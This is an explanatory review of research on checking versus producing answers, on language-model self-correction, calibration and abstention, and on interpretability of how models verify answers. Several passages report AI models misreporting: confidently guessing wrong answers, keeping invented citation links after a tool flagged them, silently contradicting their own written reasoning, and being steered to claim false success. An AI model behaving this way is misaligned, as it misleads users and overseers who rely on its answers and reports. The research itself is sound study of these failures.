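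Logical conditions are different, because a solution is easy to check but the absence of one may not be. Suppose a timetable has to satisfy thousands of rules such as "either the class is on Monday or the teacher is free on Tuesday". Anyone can check a finished timetable by going through the rules. If no timetable works, a chain of deductions that ends in a contradiction will prove it, but McConnell and colleagues note that the chain may be exponentially long. Most researchers think that no method can supply a short proof, or *short certificate*, in every such case, but nobody has proved this.

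Individual cases can still be manageable. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is very hard, and a proposed route is not itself proof that no other route is shorter. Yet McConnell and colleagues cite a team that certified the shortest route through 85,900 cities. The general approach is to divide all possible routes into groups and prove for each group that none of its routes is shorter than the proposed one.

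Checking is also arguably easier for every computation. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that every computation has a short certificate of its correctness, given either a new assumption about which problems are hard or an idealised random function that everyone can consult. The soundness is weaker than in the earlier examples, because false certificates may exist as long as they are too hard to find. Somebody also has to complete the computation before making the certificate. If searching every timetable would take a billion years, producing a certificate that no timetable works would take at least that long.

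Such certificates don't help when the right answer does not come from a computation. For example, no calculation shows that the journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so a checker needs access to a record of that fact. If it has a library catalogue, checking the date is easy, but finding the date would take the same lookup. Without a record, it can only compare the date with other claims, and a false date may be consistent with all of them.

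A photograph may also lack the information needed to judge it. For example, a photograph of a road may not show the cones that close a lane. Even when the cones are visible, nobody has written down a rule for deciding from the pixel colours whether the lane is open or closed. People can recognise a closed lane without being able to state a criterion that a program could apply.

An essay mainly lacks a stated criterion to check it against. Square roots pose a smaller version of the same problem. The square of 1.4140 is 1.999396, so whether 1.4140 is an acceptable square root of 2 depends on how much error we allow. Collberg and Proebsting had to decide how much to allow in AlgoVista, a search engine that used small checkers to identify what problem a user was trying to solve. They compared numbers only to the precision of the least precise one in the query. Their checker therefore accepts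 1.4142135623 as the square root of 2.0 but rejects 1.4140 as the square root of 2.00000.

A teacher can set criteria for an essay, such as a limit of 2,000 words and at least five sources. These are easy to check, but a bad essay can meet them all. A criterion such as "the argument is convincing" is closer to what the teacher wants, but applying it takes judgement.

### Why it depends on the task

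Checking an answer is easier than producing it for some tasks but not for others, even closely related ones, though people sometimes assume it is always easier. Checking a proposed factor of a large number takes only one division. AlgoVista's checker, however, checks a sum by adding the numbers again, which takes as much work as computing the sum in the first place.

How easy an answer is to check can depend as much on the exact wording of the question as on its subject. Anyone can check that a tour of some cities is shorter than 1,000 km by adding up the distances. But checking that a tour is the shortest possible seems to take as much computation as finding it, according to Collberg and Proebsting.

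The amount of work needed for checking can also depend on how soon we need the verdict. Many programs use a *priority queue*, a waiting list from which they always take the smallest number next. McConnell and colleagues report that a checker can eventually detect a priority queue's mistakes with a small, constant amount of work per operation. To catch each mistake as soon as it happens, the checker essentially has to run a priority queue of its own. Designers of robot monitors have to make a similar choice.

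A task can also have one part that is easy to check and another that is not. A program that sorts a list must put the items in order without losing or changing any. A checker can confirm the order in one pass, but *Certifying Algorithms* says that confirming the items are the same is as hard as sorting them. It is usually easier to prove that the program keeps the same items. If it moves items only by swapping two at a time, it can't lose any as long as the few lines of code that do the swapping are correct.

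## Do language models catch their mistakes when asked to look again?

*Intrinsic self-correction* means that a model revises its own answer with no new information from outside, such as a search result or a hint that the answer is wrong. A model can attempt this even when the answer is hard to check. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct one in the first place. For some tasks, a good explanation is that checking an answer is easier than finding one, but this isn't true of many others.

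### The early dispute

Two papers from March 2023 made self-correction look promising. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote an answer, then wrote feedback on it and revised it up to four times. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time, commented that this was slow, and replaced it with the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks.

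The largest gains were on tasks such as writing dialogue, which were scored by which version a judge preferred. In maths, the gain was at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. About a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, the gain in maths rose to more than five points.

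In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had language models write down what went wrong after a failed attempt and read these notes before trying again. They reported a gain of 20 points on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The notes helped, because the same models solved none of their failed questions when they tried again without them. But the models did not have to work out which answers were wrong, because a program compared each answer with the correct one and the models tried again only if the two didn't match.

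Huang and colleagues tested how much it helps to stop a model from revising once its answer is right. They asked models to answer, review the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers ended the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | After up to two rounds, stopping when right | After two rounds without help |
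|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Retrying only the wrong answers raises accuracy even if the retries are guesses. Each common-sense question has five options. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random choice from the other four, then guessed again from the remaining three if that was also wrong, it would have fixed about half of its errors and scored about 88%. The reported 89.7% is therefore weak evidence that the model reviewed its answers.

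Without help, GPT-3.5 did far worse on these questions after reviewing its answers than before. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so a request to review the answer may push the model towards one of them. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and accuracy fell with all three.

Huang and colleagues also found a less obvious kind of help in one of Madaan and colleagues' tasks, writing a sentence that contains 20 to 30 given words. Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%, but the request for feedback described the task more fully than the original request had. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first request, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

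A fair comparison also has to account for the extra computation that checking uses. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's maths answers, 83.0% of the final answers were correct after nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine separate answers.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

To correct itself, a model must both notice a mistake and repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of simple puzzle, such as sorting words or following objects as people swap them. Human annotators or a program marked the first mistake in each trace. The annotators had no special expertise but almost always agreed with each other.

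The researchers then asked five models to find the first mistake or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct when asked about each step separately. Each additional question gave the models another chance to raise a false alarm, so they did worse on traces with no mistakes when they had to judge every step.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistakes, Tyen and colleagues told it where the first one was. They kept the steps before the mistake, had the model write a different step in its place, and let it continue from there. On the swapped-objects puzzles, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.4% when the model restarted from a random step. On two of the other puzzle types, it corrected only about 18%. Knowing the location of a mistake clearly helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong.

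Restarting from a mistake also made some right answers wrong, because a trace can contain a mistake and still end correctly. While sorting four words, for example, PaLM 2 left out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step but put it in the correct place in its final answer.

Newer models are much better at finding these mistakes. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test with models trained to reason at length. OpenAI's o3 located between 64% and 92% of the mistakes, depending on the puzzle, while GPT-4 had located between 17% and 62% when it judged each trace as a whole. Reasoning training can matter a lot, depending on the task. On word sorting, the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B scored 50.8% and the ordinary version 2.8%, but both scored about 76% on arithmetic.

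The original finding therefore applied to the models of 2023, not to language models in general. The new scores may be slightly inflated, because the traces have been public since 2023 and could have been in the newer models' training data. The traces also contain PaLM 2's mistakes, and a model may have more trouble finding its own.

### Repaired answers and spoiled answers

A second look can turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. The *recovery rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that the model repairs. The *harm rate* is the share of initially right answers that it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, combines them in a formula:

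change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

Whether a second look raises or lowers a model's accuracy depends partly on how many answers it got right the first time. Suppose a model corrects 40% of its wrong answers and changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If it first gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, it corrects 160 answers and gets 18 newly wrong, so its accuracy rises by 14.2 percentage points. If it first gets 950 right, it corrects 20 and gets about 28 or 29 newly wrong, so its accuracy falls by about 0.9 points.

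The second look stops being worthwhile when the two terms are equal, which happens when

initial accuracy = recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate).

With the rates in this example, that is 0.40/0.43, or about 93%. The better the solver, the lower its harm rate has to be.

These rates are realistic. In Zhang's data, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek corrected 40.1% of its wrong answers on a test of causal reasoning and made 3.3% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy rose 11.2 points from about 67%. Tyen and colleagues similarly calculated that, on the swapped-objects puzzles, their method would raise a solver with 50% accuracy to 68.6% but lower one with 99% accuracy to 92.8%. Their estimate of harm is rough because it is based on only 45 right answers, three of which became wrong.

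The two rates are related to a verifier's error rates but aren't the same. A model must reject a right answer before it can change it to a wrong one, so the harm rate can't be higher than the false rejection rate. A wrong answer can stay wrong because the model accepted it, or because the model rejected it but failed to find a correct one.

### Twenty-nine open models

Zhang measured these changes in 29 open-weight models, the largest with 123 billion parameters. The tests were BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages; GSM8K, the school maths test that Huang and colleagues used; and Corr2Cause, a set of problems about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Zhang did not run every model on every test, so there were 82 combinations of model and test.

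Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of the 28 combinations for reading comprehension, 10 of the 28 for maths and 9 of the 26 for causal reasoning. Reading comprehension may have done worst because most models started above 80% accuracy, so they had many right answers that revision could make wrong. On BoolQ, for example, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones.

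A model can also improve overall while getting many previously right answers wrong. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 25.5 points in maths after a second look, the largest gain on that test, but it changed 44 of its 230 right answers (19.1%) to wrong ones.

The wording of the request also affected accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to the BoolQ questions and tried five requests, ranging from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with a neutral request to double-check. The stronger requests to switch led to additional changes, more of which made right answers wrong than made wrong answers right.

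One way to reduce the harm is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained simple predictors to decide whether a second look would help, based on the first answer and signals such as the model's confidence in it. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the selected ones raised it to 86.0%. With a Qwen3 coding model on Corr2Cause, the predictor left accuracy at 56.1%, while revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every predictor was tested on questions outside its training data.

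The records also limit what can be concluded from the other results. Zhang could check the original outputs for only two of the 82 combinations. In one, OLMo-3-7B got 533 maths questions right both before and after revision, but this was because the rules kept the first answer unless its response clearly called for a change. In 432 cases, the response gave no clear decision. In the other, Phi-4-reasoning-plus ran out of space in 650 of its 1,319 first reasoning traces, so many of its first answers came from unfinished work.

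Some of the maths scores are also suspiciously low. Llama 3.1 8B began at 17.4% in Zhang's data, but Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured 81.6% for the same model on a sample from the same test. Something in Zhang's set-up, perhaps a tight length limit, must have lowered the first score. Much of the 25.5-point gain may therefore come from a second chance to finish the sum rather than from finding a mistake. Unreadable answers count as wrong, which may also explain how one model fell from 91% to 30% on BoolQ, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

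### Tasks where a second look helps

CorrectBench, a benchmark by Tie and colleagues, compares 11 self-correction methods on common sense, maths and programming. Most of the methods that used no outside information helped on average, but a version of Reflexion without its outside tools lowered the average maths score on GSM8K by 18.8 points. Methods that could look things up or run code did somewhat better overall.

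The most striking gains were on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, where Self-Refine raised the average score from 18.6% to 40.7%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the low starting score suggests that many first answers were missing or in the wrong format. A second attempt could fix that without any improvement in scientific reasoning.

Tie and colleagues also measured recovery and harm for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, using Chain-of-Verification. In this method, the model writes questions that would test its answer, answers them and then revises. Over three difficult tests, it corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right ones wrong. They describe this as a high rate of correction with few misjudgements, but whether these rates are good enough depends on the model's initial accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model initially got 88.3% of answers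 right, then corrected 52.1% of its wrong answers and made 6.7% of its right ones wrong. By Zhang's formula, the net gain would be only about 0.2 percentage points.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks where a second pass should help. One was satisfiability, a general form of the timetable problem, in which the model must set each of several variables to true or false so that every condition on a long list holds. For the second pass, the researchers asked the models to go through the conditions one by one.

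They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives recovery and harm rates calculated from their published results on the 234 satisfiability problems and about 500 of the reasoning questions that were not multiple-choice.

| Model | Satisfiability: repaired | Satisfiability: spoiled | Reasoning: repaired | Reasoning: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 15% | 24% |
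| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 14% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 22% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 24% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 0% | 9% | 0.5% |

On the reasoning questions, the models changed up to a quarter of their right answers to wrong ones, but the same models did this to almost none of their right answers on satisfiability problems. This is probably because they can check a satisfiability answer one condition at a time. Each check is a tiny problem, and a correct assignment passes every one. A model can still misread a condition, but it doesn't have to rely on whether the whole answer looks right.

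All five models scored higher after revision, even on the reasoning questions. Four had started below 40%, so they had many more wrong answers to fix than right ones to get wrong. However, Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single first answer. Taking a vote among several answers, or initially asking the model to check each condition before answering, might have produced some of the same gain.

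To test whether ease of checking explained the results more generally, they asked two other models to rate how easy it is to check answers to 23 types of reasoning task. Self-correction tended to help more on tasks rated easier to check. The correlation between the rankings by ease of checking and by improvement was 0.65, where 1 would be an exact match. Revision lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on recommending films, which had one of the lowest ratings. But the pattern is loose. The task with the highest rating, finding the first mistake in a worked answer to a bracket-matching problem, gained only 3.1 points, while logic puzzles, which had a middling rating, gained 16.2.

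When a task has no single right answer, a model may also treat a request to review its answer as a request for a new one. Claude Haiku 4.5 evidently did this in the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words. Given a chance to reconsider, the model changed its clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models also changed many clues, but their scores rose.

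### Do the results apply to the strongest models?

Most of this evidence comes from small, open or older models, partly because of cost and limited access. Some experiments insert a mistake into a model's own output and let the model continue from there. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) explains that most closed models don't allow this. Zhang's study includes no commercial models.

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, is the strongest model in these comparisons. It corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers to the reasoning questions than the weaker models did, probably because its mistakes were harder to spot. But it changed only one in 200 of its right answers to wrong ones. Reviewing its answers raised its accuracy slightly, from 80.9% to 82.3%.

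Even strong models cannot safely review every kind of answer. For technical reasons, Stav and colleagues used the slightly older Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. When asked to look again, the model corrected 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, which could easily be due to chance. On questions near the limit of its knowledge, the model seems to have been answering again more than checking its first answer.

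Zhang's formula is only arithmetic, so it applies to any model, but the rates must be measured separately for each model and task. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any in these studies and probably make few mistakes on tests such as school maths, so an extra review there can't help much. Harder problems leave more room for improvement, and the satisfiability results suggest that strong models will do best where they can test an answer against explicit conditions.

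Asking a model to review its answer also measures only part of a modern model's self-correction. Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" and revise their reasoning before giving their first answer. Tie and colleagues suggest that this is why extra rounds of correction added little for DeepSeek-V3, which had learned from the reasoning traces of an earlier model.

Von Recum and colleagues tested this kind of correction in nine open reasoning models. They took reasoning traces that led to right answers, replaced or added to a step partway through, and let the model continue. The additions included false mathematical facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. In most cases, the model still reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts. Larger models recovered more often, and early disruptions did more damage than late ones.

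Recovery took extra reasoning, and some disruptions made the rest of the trace more than three times as long. Expressions of doubt also seemed to matter. When the researchers reworded a trace without changing its content, phrases such as "let me check" tended to disappear and accuracy fell. But the researchers used only problems that all nine models could already solve. The experiment therefore shows that a model can recover from an error someone else has inserted, which is easier than correcting its own false belief.

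### Questions of fact

A model can check a sum by redoing it, but it has no similar procedure for checking a fact it has recalled. If its parameters encode the wrong founding year for the journal *Polymer*, it will probably recall the same wrong year the second time. Asking many times and looking for disagreement can expose a random guess, but not a consistent error like this one.

A model may be able to recognise when it doesn't know the answer. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. To be useful, its confidence must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to doubt.

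A model with useful confidence can *abstain*, or decline to answer, when its confidence is too low. The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points, and abstaining scores zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), so it is worth giving only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the threshold is 90%. If it loses nothing, the model should always guess.

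Many tests reward guessing because they don't penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that evaluates AI models, introduced the AA-Omniscience test to change this. When it launched in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The current version has 3,000 questions, none of them multiple-choice, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

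Longer reasoning evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing. Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. At maximum effort, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October 2026 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. For Google's models at high effort, it was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

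These differences matter to users. Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. A model that guesses on 59% of the rest gives 295 wrong answers, so only 63% of its answers are right. A model that guesses on 4% gives 20 wrong answers, so 96% of its answers are right. The hallucination rate has to be read alongside accuracy, however, because a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. The rate also doesn't measure how often a model abstains when its answer would have been right.

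Guessing rates can change quickly between model versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A model can therefore learn to abstain more selectively, although abstaining doesn't supply the missing fact.

To catch its mistakes, a model needs an outside record to check against. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes models that used a tool to test whether the web links in their citations worked, then revised the citations. After revision, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, and Claude and Gemini models did about as well. The much smaller GPT-5-nano finished with 7.5%. It used the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 48 invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

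## What happens inside a model when it checks, and does its written check show it?

When a model checks an answer, it might work out the answer again and compare, or it might react to something more superficial. Counts of repaired and spoiled answers can't distinguish between these, because they only measure how often a second look helps. Researchers have studied the question with the methods they used on addition. They trace which parts of a network affect its verdict, then change those parts to see whether the verdict changes.

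### Judging a sum without redoing it

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each model read a word problem and a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and had to answer in one word, with no written working, whether the solution was valid. In some solutions, the researchers put a wrong number in the equation, in the final statement or in both.

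Each test item was a pair of solutions, one right and one wrong, and a model got credit only if it judged both correctly. Guessing would therefore score 25%.

| Model | Error in the equation only | Error in the final statement only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
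| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B detected nearly every error that appeared once but almost none that appeared twice. It could do the arithmetic, since all four models tested got every one of the same equations right when asked to complete them.

The researchers estimated how much each connection in a network affected the model's verdict. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce a model's preference for "valid" or "invalid". Many of these involved attention heads in the middle layers that compare the digits of the two written results. One head in Qwen2.5-1.5B links digits that match. If the equation gives 16 and the final statement gives 13, the head links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. If both numbers are 16, or both are 13, it links both pairs of digits. The researchers call such components *consistency heads*.

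These heads apply a valid test, since the two numbers agree in every correct solution. But like casting out nines, the test misses some errors, and a solution that carries an error forward will pass. Real mistakes usually are carried forward. For example, someone who thinks that 5 + 8 is 16 will normally go on to say that Jane has 16 apples.

To test the role of these heads, the researchers had Qwen2.5-1.5B read a solution with a repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from a solution in which only the equation was wrong. The model then detected many more of the repeated errors, and similar changes worked in the other three models. But the researchers also made the inserted patterns more than three times as strong, so the experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict but doesn't measure how much they normally contribute.

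### A sum that arrives too late

The models could compute 5 + 8 but didn't use the result. To find out when the sum became available, Bertolazzi and colleagues trained *linear probes*, which estimate a fact from a weighted sum of activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probes could recover the correct answer to the addition only in the higher layers, but the consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13 of 28. A forward pass runs through the layers in order, so the model makes the comparison before it has the answer.

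The other models fit this explanation less well. The probes did unusually well in the middle layers of Phi-3-Mini, which was the best at detecting repeated errors, but they also did moderately well in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was the worst.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that took Qwen2.5-1.5B's layer 22 activations at the first digit of the equation's result and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. This gave the early layers information about the sum that normally reaches only the late ones. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and the model remained nearly as good at detecting errors in the equation alone. Two of the other models also improved a lot, while Llama improved only modestly.

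Qwen2.5-1.5B could therefore compute the sum and compare numbers, but it could not pass the computed sum to the heads that compare numbers. If the model first writes "5 + 8 = 13", the 13 goes back in at the bottom layer, and the consistency heads can then compare it with the 16 in the solution. This may partly explain why models did so well on satisfiability problems when they went through the conditions one by one.

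These results come from small models, sums of single digits and immediate verdicts. Larger models may compute such easy sums in earlier layers or check them differently.

### Checking against a stated target

Checking is easier for a model when the question includes something to check the answer against. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the model wrote attempts such as "40 + 14 - 20 = 54 - 20 = 34 (not 28)". When it reached 40 × 14 / 20, it wrote "(this works)". The model always used this format, so the researchers could examine its activations just before each verdict.

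Components in the late layers made words like "success" or "failed" more likely, and 33 of the 576 attention heads attended to the target number in the question. Disabling all 33 heads, or just a well-chosen three, almost always made the model mark its correct solutions as wrong and keep trying. Disabling the late components alone had less effect.

This is close to an explicit check, with a stated criterion and a comparison that researchers can locate and switch off. But it compares only the written result with the target, not the arithmetic behind it. In the published example, the model calculated 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6. It still correctly wrote "not 28", but if the error had produced 28, that result would presumably have passed the same comparison.

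The researchers could also make the model say it had found a solution when it had not, by adding to its activations a direction they had identified with a probe.

Checking seems to be less concentrated in a more general model. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1. With hundreds of heads disabled, this model usually marked a correct solution as wrong at first, but then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. It may have several ways to check an answer. Most questions don't include a target to compare the answer with. Lee and colleagues expect models to check answers to these questions using general knowledge, but have not located where this happens.

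### Reading correctness from activations

Even without a target, a model's activations can indicate whether its answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the traces of six open reasoning models at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", so that each segment ended in an intermediate answer. They then trained small probes on the activations at the end of each segment to predict whether its answer was right.

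Each probe's score is how often it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Most of the probes scored above 0.7 on new answers from the same set of problems they had trained on, and one scored over 0.9 on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. The probes' probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, with an average error between 1 and 14 percentage points.

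Some of this information was available before the end of a segment. For one model on a set of competition-style maths problems, the probe was right 79% of the time at the end of a segment and about 65% of the time a tenth of the way through. The researchers also used the probes to stop a model once an intermediate answer looked reliable. This reduced the number of tokens by up to 24% without lowering accuracy, so the model had been generating more text after reaching answers that the probes could already identify from its activations as probably right.

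A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also detect something other than correctness. Answers to easy questions are more often right, for example, so a probe that only recognised easy questions would still do better than guessing.

The probes were also less reliable on some kinds of problem they had not been trained on. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on school maths scored 0.80 on harder maths but only 0.56 on logic puzzles, where a probe trained on the puzzles scored 0.67. On AIME, probes trained on other sets of problems gave probabilities that were off by 25 to 31 percentage points on average. A probe can therefore be a useful verifier when somebody has labelled similar answers, but its checking is a trained skill without an explicit criterion, like that of the robot monitors that read a policy's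 activations.

### Errors corrected without comment

A model can also correct an error without writing that it has found one. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote the start of a reasoning trace with a deliberate arithmetic mistake, and four open reasoning models continued the trace. The four were Qwen3-4B and three models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

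In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text added 3 and 4 to get 6. The largest model, R1-32B, continued from this, calculated that ten eggs were left and ended its trace with $20. In its final answer, it correctly wrote that 3 + 4 = 7, that nine eggs were left and that Janet earned $18, but the model never mentioned a mistake.

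The R1 models did this on 55% to 78% of questions from GSM8K, the school maths test, and on 41% to 59% of a harder set. They corrected the planted error within the trace on fewer than 6% of the GSM8K questions. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected 42.7% of the GSM8K errors in its trace and another 20.1% only in its final answer.

Phan and colleagues call this *hidden self-correction*. The correction is visible in the final answer, but the model doesn't acknowledge that the answer contradicts its trace. In the published examples, the model redoes the whole calculation, so it may be solving the problem a second time without detecting an error.

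The researchers tested two simpler explanations. The models might have memorised the answers to a public test, so the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the questions with new names and numbers. The models might also have ignored the trace and solved the question from scratch, so the researchers either hid the question or made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The table shows the share of all questions in which a wrong trace led to a right answer.

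| Model | No planted error | Planted error | Planted error, new questions | Planted error, question hidden | Planted error, answer refers to trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.2% | 20.1% | 48.7% | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| R1-8B | 1.9% | 55.1% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 31.6% |
| R1-14B | 0.5% | 77.4% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 55.3% |
| R1-32B | 0.5% | 74.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 62.6% |

Memorised answers can't explain the results on new questions. The tests of whether the models ignored the trace are less conclusive. Recovery fell in both versions for every model, so some corrections probably came from returning to the question. Even with the question hidden, the trace contains most of the numbers needed to redo the calculation. For example, R1-32B could read there that Janet ate three eggs and baked with four, then add them again. The tests therefore rule out that a model ignores its trace completely,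 but it may still take the numbers from the trace and redo the arithmetic.

The first column of results, which covers the models' own mistakes, is the most important for self-checking. A wrong trace led to a right answer on fewer than 2% of all questions, partly because most traces were right to begin with. R1-8B's trace was wrong on 17.5% of questions, and it recovered on 1.9%, or about 11% of its wrong traces. The other models recovered from between 5% and 9% of theirs. All of these recovery rates are far below those for planted errors.

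A likely reason is that the models would not have made the planted mistakes themselves. A model that reliably adds 3 and 4 can easily correct GPT-5's 6 to a 7. But a model that has misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again when it checks its answer.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues then looked for a sign of these corrections in the activations. They collected pairs of runs on 1,000 training questions. In one run of each pair, both the trace and the final answer were right. In the other, the trace was wrong because of a planted error, but the final answer was still right. They averaged the activations at each layer over all the tokens of the final answer and calculated

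*v* = average of (*h*<sub>planted</sub> − *h*<sub>ordinary</sub>),

where *h* is the averaged activations for one run. They call *v* the *critique vector*. To interpret it, they looked at which words it makes more likely. For R1-32B these included "Wait", "however" and the Chinese for "but actually", and for Qwen3-4B they included "wrongly" and "Nope".

The researchers then *steered* models by adding the vector to their activations or subtracting it, and asked them to find the first mistake in worked maths solutions and in the puzzle traces that Tyen and colleagues had collected. Adding the vector raised accuracy by about 2 points on the maths solutions and by 1 to 7 points on the puzzles. Subtracting it lowered accuracy in every case. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect, so the vector contains more than a general association with error.

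The effect on recovery from planted errors was larger. Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K questions with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%.

The benefit on ordinary tests is less clear. On AIME 2024, the largest gain was 3.3 points, or one question out of 30. On GSM8K without planted errors, Qwen3-4B improved from 57.7% to 62.9%, but elsewhere in the paper it gets 96% of GSM8K questions right. Something in the set-up must have lowered its score, and steering may have helped with that problem rather than with finding mistakes.

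It is also unclear what the vector represents. The final answer contradicts the trace in every run with a planted error and agrees with it in every ordinary run, so the vector could represent that contradiction, or just the presence of a faulty trace, rather than whatever led the model to the right answer.

Phan and colleagues tested whether a faulty trace was the whole explanation. They trained a probe to distinguish the same two kinds of run, then applied it to runs where the model had not recovered from the planted error. The probe labelled 64% to 68% of these as recoveries, compared with at least 98.6% of the real recoveries. It evidently detects more than the faulty trace, but if it detected only recovery, it should have labelled almost none of the failures as recoveries.

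### Written checks that rarely change the answer

Reasoning models often keep writing after they reach an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined the written reasoning of eight models on five sets of maths problems, comparing each candidate answer with the next. More than 90% of the passages between candidates left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also did more of this checking on easier problems than on harder ones.

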